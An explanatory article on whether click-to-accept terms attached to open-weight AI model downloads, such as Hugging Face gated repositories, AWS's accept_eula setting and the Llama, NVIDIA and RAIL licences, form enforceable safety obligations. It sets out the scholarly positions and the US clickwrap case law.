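# Do click-to-accept terms on AI model downloads create binding safety obligations?

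## How a gated download works and what its terms ask

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot or an image generator consists mainly of its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it, and anyone who has the file can then run the model on their own hardware, change it and pass it on. These published models are usually called open-weight models. Most are released through a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. The best known hub is Hugging Face.

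A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control over them. It cannot switch off or monitor a copy on someone else's machine. Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for Llama users that it has no access to what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it. The developer can still attach terms to the file. Many of these terms protect its business. Meta, for instance, requires anyone who builds a product on Llama to display the words "Built with Llama". Others are safety terms, which forbid harmful uses or require safeguards.

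Users commonly accept these terms by clicking a button on a web page before the download starts. The click may or may not form a contract. If it does, the contract may bind only the person who clicked, not others who later get the file, and it may still go unenforced. Much depends on the layout of the page, the label on the button and the exact wording of the licence.

### From the model page to the file

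By default, anyone can download a model's files from its page on Hugging Face. A developer who wants more control can require visitors to request access, as *Gated models*, part of Hugging Face's documentation, explains. Visitors must then log in to a Hugging Face account and fill in a form on the model's page, using a browser rather than a script. The form can display the licence, though visitors sometimes have to expand a section to see it. For Llama 2, chip maker Intel's set-up guide *How to Enable Hugging Face* directs readers to click "Expand to review and access", read the licence, fill in some details, tick a box to acknowledge the terms and press "Submit".

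Hugging Face's default form asks users only to agree to share their username and email address with the developer. Its button reads "Agree and send request to access repo" ("repo" is short for repository, the folder that holds the model's files). The default wording does not mention the licence, so a developer who wants the click to cover it has to add that. Hugging Face lets developers add a message above the form, checkboxes, and extra fields for company, country or purpose, and change the button's label to something like "Acknowledge license".

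The sample message in the documentation is a safety term, a promise not to use the model for "experiments that cause harm to human subjects". Such a promise appears on the web page, not in the licence file distributed with the weights, so copies of the model don't include it. Another sample combines a gate with the MIT licence, a short standard text that forbids no uses. A model can have a gate without a restrictive licence, or the reverse.

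Approval is automatic by default, and the files open as soon as the user has shared the details. If the developer chooses manual approval, it reviews each request and accepts or rejects it, and a rejected user cannot apply again. CUDDLIU, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, asked Meta to reconsider a refusal for one of its image models, gave an employer and a job title, and promised that the robots involved had no military or surveillance purpose. Meta could not check that promise from the form. The gate can automatically check only terms about location. For example, a developer whose licence excludes the European Union can have Hugging Face turn away visitors whose internet address places them there.

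Developers can withdraw access at any time without notice, which stops further downloads but does not affect files the user already has. They can also add people who never requested access, so a name on the list of accepted users does not prove that the person clicked to accept the terms. Developers can download a report of each user's account name, full name, email address, status and time of request, but it does not include the wording the user saw.

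Hugging Face grants access to gated models only to individuals, never to organisations, but software can then use an individual's access. After accepting the terms once, the user can log in from a command line, which prints a web address and a short code. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the user enters the code in a browser, and the program saves and keeps renewing an access token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. Scripts can then fetch the files without anyone returning to the form. For companies, Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends that one employee request access to a gated model, create a token that opens only that model, and put the token into the company's production system. Since June 2026, Hugging Face has also let automated build jobs read gated models through a user who has access. A single request can also cover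 models that do not exist yet. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, developers on the hub's Enterprise plan can group their models so that one request opens all of them, "including future ones".

Amazon's cloud service SageMaker offers many of the same models through a catalogue called JumpStart, where the act of acceptance refers directly to the licence. AWS's *Model sources and license agreements* describes two ways to accept. In the graphical interface, a pop-up window shows the licence text before the user deploys a model that requires acceptance. In code, the user must change a setting named `accept_eula` (EULA stands for end-user licence agreement) from False to True. The programmer can do that without opening the licence, and a colleague who later runs the same script does not have to change the setting. AWS's *ModelAccessConfig*, the technical page for this setting,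 states that the user is responsible for reading the terms.

Amazon requires a user to accept the terms before fine-tuning a model, which means training it further to adapt it to a task. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the user can later deploy the result without accepting anything. The developer's licence may well still cover the modified version, as Meta's does, but Amazon shows no reminder of this to people who deploy it from the same account.

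### Forbidden uses, the next recipient, and safeguards

The terms of a gated download often come in two parts, a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts these policies with model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. A model card may also list unsuitable uses, but it has no legal force. The policy gets its force from the licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires the user to comply with the policy and makes it part of the agreement "by reference", a standard way to bring an outside document into a contract.

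The core promise in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is to "not use, or allow others to use" the model for the purposes it lists. The list opens with violations of the law or of other people's rights, such as violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children. Criminal law already forbids much of this, but other entries cover conduct that would otherwise be lawful. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help run the city of Burlington's grid. The policy forbids this because the grid is critical infrastructure, and government certification makes no difference. The scope of "allow others" is less clear. It might cover a user who builds a service for known abusers, or one who merely leaves the file where a colleague can copy it.

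The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), a family of standard licences in use since 2022, work in a similar way but list the forbidden uses in the licence itself. AWS includes two of them among the common licences for the models in its catalogue. Meta's policies link to a web page for the most recent copy, so the list there can change after a user has clicked to accept, while a list inside a licence file stays as it was on the day of the download.

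A second group of terms concerns the people who get the model next. The Open Model License from the chip maker NVIDIA includes the clause "You must give any other recipients of the Model a copy of this Agreement". Meta requires the same of anyone who redistributes Llama, along with a short notice file that names the licence. The RAIL texts require more, because whoever shares the model has to write the use restrictions into their own agreement with the next person, as enforceable terms. The next person can learn from a copy of the licence what the developer expects, but an agreement creates a new promise, though one made in the first instance to the sharer. NVIDIA's requirement is also limited, since users may put different terms on their own modifications as long as they handle the original model as the licence requires.

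Duties to keep safeguards in place are less common, and NVIDIA's Open Model License, last modified in October 2025, has the clearest example. If a user disables, weakens or circumvents a safety guardrail in the model "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case", then "your rights under this Agreement will automatically terminate". A hospital could therefore replace a filter that blocks medical images with one that suits its work. Termination requires no warning or decision by NVIDIA, so a user could lose the licence without knowing it. The definition of a guardrail is less clear. It covers technical limitations, encryption and authentication as well as safety guardrails "contained in the Model". A separate filter program in the same download probably qualifies. The safeguard people most often remove from open-weight models is the trained tendency to refuse harmful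 requests, and it is uncertain whether a court would call that pattern in the weights a guardrail.

### Which releases still carry such terms

By late 2026, developers had taken different approaches to licensing. Meta's Llama models, through Llama 4, remain under their community licences and use policies. NVIDIA still posts the licence with the guardrail clause, and its separate Community Model License also forbids users to bypass safety guardrails.

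Other releases have dropped the safety terms. In spring 2026 Google released its Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits any use and mainly requires copies to keep the licence text and notices. Earlier Gemma versions came under Google's own licence, which included a list of prohibited uses and which The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* describes as more restrictive. By the time Gemma 4 came out, users had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already released its V3 model in December 2024 with a list of forbidden uses, but it released R1 under the MIT licence a month later and has used that licence for its main models since.

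NVIDIA's change is the easiest to trace, because both texts are on its website. The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April drops the guardrail clause and the reference to the company's ethics terms. Its licence is irrevocable, except that it ends for users who bring certain patent or copyright suits. The duty to pass on a copy of the agreement remains, but the agreement no longer contains a safety term.

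Meta has used both standard and custom licences. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta "strongly" recommends additional guardrails but does not require them. The card also mentions a usage policy, but Apache 2.0 has no clause that would make such a policy part of the licence. Two months later, Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). For safety, the announcement cites extra training and tests against the company's own risk thresholds. Meta may be reserving custom terms for its strongest models, but the terms it advertised for this one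 are commercial.

The terms on the same weights can also depend on where users download them. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that users can get Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face and from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta notes that hosts of its Llama models may add their own terms. NVIDIA's catalogue adds its own terms to GLM-5.3 Flash, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. The catalogue entry, *GLM-5.3 Flash*, puts the download under NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement and lists the MIT licence as additional information.

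Whether the click is binding hardly matters to safety for Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer, because their users make no safety promises. It does matter for Llama, NVIDIA's older licence, the RAIL family and any terms other developers put behind a gate.

### Contract, copyright and the click

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. In American law it takes an offer, an acceptance and something of value from each side. The developer of a gated model offers access to the file, and the user promises to do or not do certain things with it and sometimes also gives contact details. Someone who breaks a contract may have to pay for the loss or, less often, obey an order to stop. Under a rule called privity, these obligations and remedies apply only between the parties. A developer can hold Ms A to her promise, but that promise does not bind Mr B, who made none, merely because he has the same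 file.

A licence is permission to do something that the owner of a right could otherwise forbid. For software and text, that right is usually copyright, which gives an author control over copying, adapting and distributing an original work. Copyright holds against everyone, including people who have never heard of the author, so the documents behind the gate usually combine a licence with a contract. NVIDIA's older text describes itself as a legal agreement between two parties and also grants rights "explicitly conditioned on Your full compliance". If copyright protects the weights, a stranger who copies them needs permission, which is available only under the terms. If it does not, the developer is left mainly with the contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Lawyers dispute whether a file of numbers that a machine computed qualifies for copyright.

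A user can accept terms without reading them. Courts look for assent, meaning conduct that a reasonable observer would take as agreement, and for online terms they classify that conduct by the design of the page. In clickwrap, the user clicks a box or button labelled as agreement to the terms. In a sign-in wrap, the click has another main purpose, such as opening an account, and a nearby line states that it also accepts the terms. Browsewrap terms are simply posted on the site, and the owner claims that anyone who uses the site has accepted them. American courts usually enforce clickwrap and are wary of browsewrap, while the enforceability of a sign-in wrap tends to depend on how noticeable the line was.

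Gated downloads fall into several of these categories. The Llama 2 form, which has a box to tick to acknowledge the licence, is clickwrap, even if the user had to expand a panel to read the licence. Hugging Face's default button is closer to a sign-in wrap, and perhaps not even that, because its text concerns contact details and the licence may appear only elsewhere on the page. The `accept_eula` setting resembles clickwrap, except that the user types their agreement instead of clicking. NVIDIA's licences add a browsewrap clause as a fallback, under which anyone who uses, copies or modifies the model agrees to the terms. The clause is aimed at people who never saw a gate, but it is weak because many of them will not have seen the clause either.

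### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose an engineer named Ana, who works at a company that makes photo-editing software, finds an image model on Hugging Face. She logs in with her own account, opens the panel with the licence, ticks the box and downloads the weights. Under the terms, she promises not to use the model, or allow others to use it, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and to impose the same terms on anyone she shares it with. Meta's *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy*, written for a family of speech translation models, has a similar clause on using people's likeness without consent. Hugging Face's records show that Ana requested access but do not name her employer, although NVIDIA's licence names "the Legal Entity You represent" as its party and Meta treats the Llama licence as extending to the company an employee works for.

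Ana saves the file to the company's shared storage. Some months later her colleague Ben, who has no Hugging Face account and has never seen the model's page, copies it for a project of his own. The token arrangement that Hugging Face recommends to companies puts many people in Ben's position, and so do cloud hosts. Exoscale, a cloud provider, needs one user's token to import a gated model and then works from its own stored copy. Ben has promised the developer nothing himself, but his company may have promised something through Ana, and Ana may have broken her own promise by leaving the file where he could copy it.

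Chloe has no connection with any of them. She wants to run the model on her home computer, so she searches the hub and downloads a compressed version uploaded by a stranger. This compression, called quantisation, stores each number in the file with fewer digits, with little loss of accuracy. When Meta compressed Muse Glimmer to about four bits per number, the smallest version needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 64, and accuracy fell by an average of one per cent across 15 benchmarks. The stranger left out the licence, the use policy and the notice file, as re-uploaders often do, and did not switch on a gate.

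Some people look for ungated copies for innocent reasons. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had been waiting for access to several Llama models, and another member suggested an ungated version, such as those from Unsloth, a company that publishes optimised copies of popular models. An ungated copy can still have the licence attached, so its users can read it, but Chloe's copy has nothing attached. If she uses it to make the images that Ana promised not to make, the developer has no click, form or account record with her name on it.

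## Four answers and who gives them

People who have studied these licences disagree about whether Ana, Ben and Chloe owe the developer anything. Supporters of responsible-AI licences think all three may. Sceptics think Ana might, but Ben and Chloe almost certainly do not. Critics of fine print care less about the legal answer, because hardly anyone reads the terms. Some lawmakers and researchers think acceptance could create real duties if it took more than a click.

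### The case that the terms bind

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, made the fullest case for safety terms. Several of them belong to the initiative behind the RAIL licences. Companies and governments had published many ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could go to court over a breach of one. A licence, which the team defines as a contract and not a mere permit, would change that. Their argument runs as follows:

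1. A developer holds intellectual property in its model, and owners may decide on what terms others use their property.
2. Software owners have long restricted what users do, for example by limiting a program to internal use or to certain countries. A ban on harmful uses is another restriction of this kind.
3. People who take a model under a licence agree to its restrictions.
4. The developer can sue those who break them, both for breach of contract and for infringement.
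5. A licence can therefore turn an ethical guideline into a legal duty.

To show that this was practical, the team wrote sample clauses. The Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI, opposes using AI to imitate someone's appearance or voice in order to damage their reputation, and in the matching clause the user promises not to do so. Other clauses are based on a model's known weaknesses. IBM's fact sheet for a weather model reports very poor predictions outside the northeastern United States, so the sample clause forbids using the model there.

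Contractor and colleagues expect few lawsuits. Company lawyers already review the licences of software their engineers want to use, so the team expects firms to obey the terms rather than risk litigation. This is plausible for Ana's employer, but much less so for someone like Chloe, who has no legal department. The team concedes that licences are useful only if someone enforces them, and that an independent developer would struggle to enforce one against a large corporation. It suggests public lists of violations and help from volunteer lawyers. It also warns against vague terms. One well-known software licence requires people to use the program "for Good, not Evil", and most can persuade themselves that they do.

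Many developers have adopted the idea. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories under responsible-AI licences by the end of 2023. They want standard clauses because many slightly different licences could confuse users and make the licences less effective, but they would allow custom terms in fields such as medicine. The count measures adoption by developers, not whether users complied.

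Meta has relied on its terms in dealings with the US government. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on the risks of open-weight models. Meta (2024) replied that its licence and acceptable use policy "must be agreed to before the model is made available by Meta". This statement covers only copies that come from Meta. The agency also asked whether open models could make AI less fair in areas such as health care and housing. Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its policy prohibits.

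Meta was arguing against restrictions on open releases, so it had a reason to present its terms as a safeguard. Elsewhere in the same document, it gave them a smaller role. When asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after release, Meta said it knew of no technical method that a determined and well-resourced actor could not defeat. It said it therefore concentrates on assessing models before release and learning about risks from the community afterwards.

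On this view, Ana owes the developer everything she promised. Ben's position depends on who the licensee is. The sample licence by Contractor and colleagues covers use by the licensee and by "any third party subject to Your control". If the licensee is the company, the company is responsible for what Ben does at work.

Supporters of the licences can argue that Chloe either accepts the terms and has to obey them, or does not accept them and infringes the developer's rights by copying the model without permission. The sample licence and Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, like NVIDIA's licences, treat use as agreement. But the claim that Chloe accepted is weak, because her copy came with no terms to accept. The claim that she infringes holds only if the developer owns a right that strangers can infringe.

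### The case that the terms are a mirage

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, deny that the developer has such a right. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is a professor of intellectual property law at Stanford. Their argument covers both AI models and the text and images that models produce. Applied to weights, it has these steps:

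1. Weights probably have no copyright. A training process sets the numbers, not a human author, and the numbers serve a function.
2. An open-source licence works because the owner can withdraw permission to use a copyrighted work. Without copyright, the developer has no permission to withdraw.
3. The developer still has a contract claim, but some courts hold that federal copyright law displaces contracts that try to recreate its protections.
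4. A valid contract binds only the people who made it, and users often upload models again with the licence changed or missing.
5. Developers have not gone to court over their responsible-use terms, even where misuse is plain.
6. Developers and policymakers should therefore not rely on the terms.

The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence about the law, because developers might think their terms are valid but see little point in suing anonymous users with no money. Henderson and Lemley reply that some developers are among the world's largest companies and can afford lawyers. They offer another explanation, which suggests that the lawsuits may never come. AI companies train on material collected from other people's websites, often against those sites' terms, and are defending many lawsuits over it. If they persuaded a court to enforce their own terms of use, they would strengthen the terms of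 websites that forbid AI training. If they lost, the ruling could weaken terms of use for everyone.

In her 2023 article *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*, the licensing lawyer Kate Downing had already questioned whether such terms could be enforced.

Henderson and Lemley accept that the clickwrap on the official pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion can make a contract. They think safety terms are more likely to be enforced than bans on competition. A rule against using a model's output to train a rival controls copying and adaptation, as copyright does. Courts have good policy reasons to uphold a rule against impersonating real people, because it protects the separate interests of privacy and reputation. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific terms with little connection to copying to have the best chance.

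They even think enforceable terms could do something legislation could not. The First Amendment prevents American lawmakers from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private developer might be able to forbid it by contract. Still, they prefer "statutory provisions, not private fiat", because legislation goes through a political process and a company writes its terms alone. They also worry that safety terms discourage honest researchers from testing models while doing little to stop people who mean harm.

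Ana's promise not to make sexual images of real people without their consent is specific and has little to do with copying, so by Henderson and Lemley's reasoning it could well survive in court. The developer might also have a claim against her for passing on the model without its terms. Ben and Chloe have made no promise, and if the weights lack copyright, Chloe has not infringed anything either. The terms would therefore work best against the person who accepted them to download the model, who is probably not the person most likely to misuse it.

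### The case against governing by fine print

Critics of standard-form contracts argue that few people read online terms, fewer understand them, and a rule cannot guide people who do not know about it. They also object that the company writes the terms alone and can often change them later. They conclude that such terms are a poor way to govern behaviour, even if a court would enforce them.

This criticism is older than generative AI. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that laws requiring companies to disclose information mostly fail because people do not read or use the information. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin warned in 2016 of "mass governance by information that we do not see and cannot manage".

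The most recent evidence about AI companies comes from *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), by the law professors Newman and Sawicki. They studied 86 generative AI tools and found that every one had terms. Under the overwhelming majority of these terms, users give the provider a licence to whatever they submit. Users also frequently promise not to infringe copyright, and virtually all the terms let the provider demand compensation from users who break such promises, even unknowingly.

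The terms on disputes also favour the provider. Most require users to bring disputes in the provider's home territory, and most limit the damages users can win. About 51 per cent of the AI tools required arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, and 47 per cent barred class actions. Both figures are lower, though, than the 66 and 65 per cent that an earlier study found in online terms across many industries.

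Most of the providers can change the terms whenever they like, while users cannot. Newman and Sawicki doubt that better consent procedures would help much, and they recommend that lawmakers void some one-sided terms. Companies have a reason to keep even void terms, because people who think the terms are binding may give up valid claims. Newman and Sawicki therefore also suggest penalties for companies that use many such terms together.

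The study concerns terms that take rights away from users, whereas safety terms protect other people from users. Newman and Sawicki also accept that the terms bind. They cite a 2006 article by Lemley himself, which reported that every court to consider a clickwrap licence had enforced it. Their complaint depends on the terms being binding, because an unfair term that bound nobody would do much less harm.

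Their point about void terms also complicates the claim that unread terms have no effect. A customer may look up the arbitration clause after something has gone wrong and decide not to sue. But a safety term has to influence people before they misuse the model, when they have little reason to look anything up.

Contractor and colleagues reply that company lawyers read licences even if their engineers do not. Henderson and Lemley partly agree, since they expect some corporate users to obey legally doubtful terms to avoid a costly lawsuit. The criticism of fine print is therefore stronger for individuals than for companies with legal departments.

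If the critics are right, the difference between Ana and Chloe matters much less than a lawyer would suppose. Ana may have ticked the box without opening the panel, in which case she knows no more about the rules than Chloe. A law against making or sharing such images would cover Ana, Ben and Chloe, whether or not they had clicked.

### The case for making acceptance count

No single work defends this position as fully as others defend the alternatives, so the argument here draws on several sources. On this view, a click creates a weak duty, but the problems that make it weak could be fixed. The developer does not know who clicked, whether that person had authority to bind an employer, or what happened to the file afterwards. Developers could check identities, ask the organisation to sign and require reports on use, and legislators could attach consequences to a breach. People who accepted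 terms this way would have enforceable duties that they knew about.

Contractor and colleagues suggest some of these measures themselves. They say a licence could require yearly audits or regular reports where misuse is hard to detect. Their sample licence lets the developer demand that a user who breaks the terms destroy every copy and certify this in writing. They also mention a medical imaging centre at Stanford that makes people accept a research use agreement before getting its datasets.

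Researchers on structured access go further. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them the file. The developer can then enforce its terms by closing a user's account. The drawback for open-weight models is that nobody outside the company receives the weights.

Meta published a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sounds, but gave the model only to a small group of researchers. It told the NTIA it was worried about voice impersonation. So for a model it considered risky enough, Meta chose the recipients instead of relying on click-to-accept terms.

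Governments could put public authority behind licences. The NTIA's report on open-weight models listed, as one option, requiring developers to get a government agency's approval of a model's licence before releasing the weights. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires a specific licence term. As Henderson and Lemley describe it, a company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to put hidden markings in its output that identify the content as AI-generated. If the company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

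Henderson and Lemley are sceptical, because a company may be unable to enforce the contract term that the Act requires. But the duty to stop using the system comes from the Act itself, so it does not depend entirely on contract law. Henderson and Lemley want lawmakers to ban harmful uses directly instead, which would make the licence unnecessary for that purpose.

A stricter process would change Ana's position most. Someone would check who she was, and an authorised person at her company would sign. The agreement could list the employees allowed to use the model, so Ben would need to join the list before he accessed the file. Chloe would still be outside the agreement if someone passed her the weights, because she would have promised the developer nothing. A statute could cover her if it applied to everyone who used or shared the model, but her duty would then come from the statute rather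 than from accepting terms.

### Where they divide

The four positions differ least on whether a contract forms. Contractor and colleagues, Henderson and Lemley, and Newman and Sawicki all accept that a clear click on the developer's own page can form one. Doubts remain about weaker gates, such as Hugging Face's default button, and about whether an employee's click binds the employer.

They disagree much more about later recipients, where the central question is who, if anyone, owns rights in the weights. If courts found that weights qualify for copyright, the dilemma for Chloe would be serious, and Henderson and Lemley would lose their main premise.

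Enforcement is a separate problem because a developer with a good claim may not want to sue, or may be unable to find the person who broke the terms. Supporters count on the threat of a lawsuit, while sceptics doubt that developers will ever sue.

The only point no court can settle is whether safety terms change people's behaviour. If people who accept the terms act no differently from people who never saw them, a valid contract with Ana would let the developer sue her after the harm but would not have prevented it. If the terms change what companies allow their employees to do, they could be useful even where a court would not enforce them.

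## Does the click make a contract, and with whom?

Even if Ana ticked the box beside the licence without opening it, she is usually bound by it in the United States, because courts there judge agreement by outward conduct. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the example of a customer at a car dealer who signs a paper headed "contract" and so accepts its terms, even without reading them. If people had to read terms to be bound by them, online terms would bind almost nobody, because so few people open them.

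The same rule protects users, because a company cannot hold people to terms hidden in a page that no reasonable person would take for an offer. Most disputes about online terms concern sign-in wraps, which fall between hidden terms and click-to-accept terms.

### The test in American courts

Contract formation is a matter of state law, but the states differ little on it, and federal courts decide many of the cases. In the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the appeals court for California and other western states applied a two-step test to users who did not actually know the terms:

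1. The page must give "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms.
2. The user must take some action, such as clicking a button or ticking a box, that "unambiguously manifests" assent to them.

At the first step, judges look at the page's design and the kind of transaction. They consider the notice's size and colour, its distance from the button, and what else on the page competes for attention. They also expect people to look harder for terms when opening an account or starting a subscription than when making a single purchase.

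At the second step, the Ninth Circuit requires the page to state which action counts as agreement. "By clicking Continue, you agree to the Terms" is enough if the button is labelled "Continue", but "I agree to the Terms" above a button with a different label is not. The party relying on the contract must prove on the balance of probabilities that it exists.

Clickwrap satisfies both steps at once. The Ninth Circuit describes it as "presumptively enforceable", and in 1996 another appeals court enforced an on-screen licence for boxed software in ProCD v. Zeidenberg. Users who actually knew the terms are also easier to bind, so on a badly designed page, someone who read the licence may have more obligations than someone who didn't.

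### What the screens looked like

In Specht v. Netscape (2002), the case closest to a model download, users had downloaded a free program called SmartDownload and later sued Netscape, complaining that it tracked their internet use. Netscape pointed to an arbitration clause in the program's licence, but the download page mentioned the licence only below the download button, where users had to scroll to see it. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, held that no contract had formed, because clicking "Download" showed that users wanted the program, not that they agreed to terms they had no reason to know about.

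Unlike SmartDownload, Netscape's Communicator software required users to view and accept a licence that appeared automatically, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp*. A model page without a gate, which lists the licence and the weights as separate files, looks much more like SmartDownload than Communicator.

Later cases depended on smaller details. ClassPass sells access to gyms and fitness classes, and in Chabolla v. ClassPass (2025) the Ninth Circuit found fault with all three of its sign-up screens. As the Sixth Circuit describes the first, users could type an email address and press "Continue" or use a Facebook button below it, and the notice about terms was below both. The Ninth Circuit majority reasoned that people signing up by email would press "Continue" and never look further down. On another screen the notice began "By signing up", but the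 button read "Continue", so users could not be sure which click counted. On the third, the notice read "I agree to" the terms, and the button read "Redeem now".

JustAnswer, a website that connects users with experts, failed the same test two months later. People paid $1 to $5 to ask a question, and the terms then enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. One version of the payment page printed the notice of these terms in small grey text on a grey background, away from the button. Another had readable text in much the same place. A third placed "I agree" beside a box that was already ticked, above a button marked "Connect now". The Ninth Circuit rejected this last notice without considering its size or position, because nothing on the page told users that "Connect now" meant agreement. The court added that it might have ruled differently if users had ticked the box themselves.

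Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one criticising the precedent it followed. He argued that traditional contract law lets a court infer assent from conduct and does not require a company to spell out what a click means. The Second Circuit had taken that view in Edmundson v. Klarna (2023), where it accepted a notice beginning "I agree" without any "by clicking" clause. The same weak notice might therefore bind a user in a federal court in New York but not in one in California.

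Two appeals courts then reached opposite results in 2026 on similar pages. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), a man had subscribed to a video service on a page with two large red buttons for annual and monthly plans. An underlined link to the terms appeared beneath them in small grey type, among notes on age limits and automatic renewal. The majority found that a reasonable user could easily miss the link, so no contract had formed. In the Rocket Mortgage case, a man looking to refinance his home had pressed a large green button marked "Calculate". The notice was below it in much smaller type, but the Sixth Circuit held that he had agreed to the terms.

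The law firm Proskauer (2026) sees no necessary conflict between the rulings, because the screens differed and the courts applied the law of different states. The mortgage page was uncluttered, its link was bright blue on white, and the notice tied agreement to "clicking the button above". A second page repeated the notice, and the site scrolled automatically to show the notice and button together. The video service's link was the same grey as the text around it.

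These differences are real but small. The Sixth Circuit called its own case a close question, and two trial judges in Michigan had disagreed about the same website. In the video case, a dissenting judge thought the grey link stood out well against the black background and that no reasonable person would have missed it. In April 2026, a trial judge in California held that ClassPass, which lost the leading case, had formed a contract through similar screens from the same period. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026) that judges keep ruling on what consumers expect without citing any evidence about consumers. He recommends that companies use clickwrap rather than risk relying on such pages.

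An AI company lost on the same ground in August 2026. Austin Skaggs sued xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, alleging that it had disclosed private information from his conversations. xAI asked the court in California to send the case to Texas, as its terms provided. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes the two screens xAI relied on. The sign-up page was black and had four buttons for different ways of registering. Below the buttons were the line "Already have an account? Sign in", an empty space, and a grey notice with the links in white. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop at the line about existing accounts, which did not apply to them. On the chat page, the text box was in the top third of the screen and the notice was at the very bottom.

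The judge accepted that Skaggs should have expected some terms, because he had opened an optional account and used it repeatedly for sensitive questions, but that did not make up for a notice he was unlikely to see. xAI had won earlier disputes over similar clauses, but in two of them the users had conceded that they saw the terms. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* (Goldman, 2026) describes the fixes as "trivially easy to implement".

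### Does it matter that these were arbitration cases?

In nearly all these cases the user sued the company, and the company wanted to move the dispute to an arbitrator or a court of its choice. Nobody accused Skaggs of misusing Grok. A developer enforcing a safety term would instead be suing a user over what that user had done with the model.

The rules on contract formation are nevertheless the same for arbitration clauses as for other terms. The Eleventh Circuit quotes the Supreme Court's statement that federal policy is about "treating arbitration contracts like all others". The general presumption in favour of arbitration does not help a company prove that there was an agreement. If a user did not have adequate notice of the terms, he has not agreed to any of them. By the reasoning in Skaggs's case, he had not agreed to any rules of conduct in xAI's terms either.

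Still, the change of roles could influence close cases. A judge considering a small grey link may be less forgiving of a user who made abusive images than of a tenant or subscriber trying to get into court. The content of the term might also matter. The Eleventh Circuit remarked that the video service could easily have mentioned arbitration in its link but didn't. A ban on sexual images of real people would surprise few users of an image model, whereas Meta's ban on using its models to help run a city's power grid might surprise an engineer at the electric company.

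One older decision, Register.com v. Verio (2004), does concern a duty of conduct. Register.com, which registers internet domain names, let the public look up who owned a domain, and it attached to each answer terms that forbade using the data for mass marketing. Verio, a competitor for related services, used a program to collect the data every day and solicited Register.com's customers with it. Verio argued that the terms arrived only after the data. The Second Circuit held that Verio was probably bound, because it kept coming back knowing the conditions, and upheld an order to stop. The case shows that a court can enforce a limit on use without a tick box, but the ruling depended on Verio's admission that it knew the terms.

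### The gate, step by step

The Llama 2 form is the easiest to assess. The box to acknowledge the licence gives Ana notice that there are terms, and ticking it has no other purpose. She can tick it without opening the panel that holds the text. In Massel v. SuccessfulMatch (2025), a trial judge refused to enforce a dating site's terms because the site did not make users scroll through them. The Ninth Circuit reversed because users had to tick an "Agree" box to get in (Goldman 2025, *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*). "Acknowledge" is slightly weaker than "accept", since it can mean only confirming receipt, but beside a licence a court would probably treat the two alike.

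Hugging Face's default form is different because it asks users only to agree to share their contact details. In the Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), a home alarm company's web form described its terms as "Terms and Consent to Communicate, for Notifications and Alerts". Because the form asked for contact information, the court found that a reasonable consumer would think the terms covered only communications. The notice also said that users agreed by "submitting" their number, while the button was labelled "Next". The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but Hugging Face's default form gives users even less notice of broader terms, because its text does not mention the licence at all.

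The developer can fix this by adding a sentence above the button, such as "By clicking the button below, you accept the licence", with a clear link to the licence. The sentence and the button should match. A developer that relabels the button "Acknowledge license" but leaves a notice about "submitting a request" recreates the mismatch in the alarm company's form.

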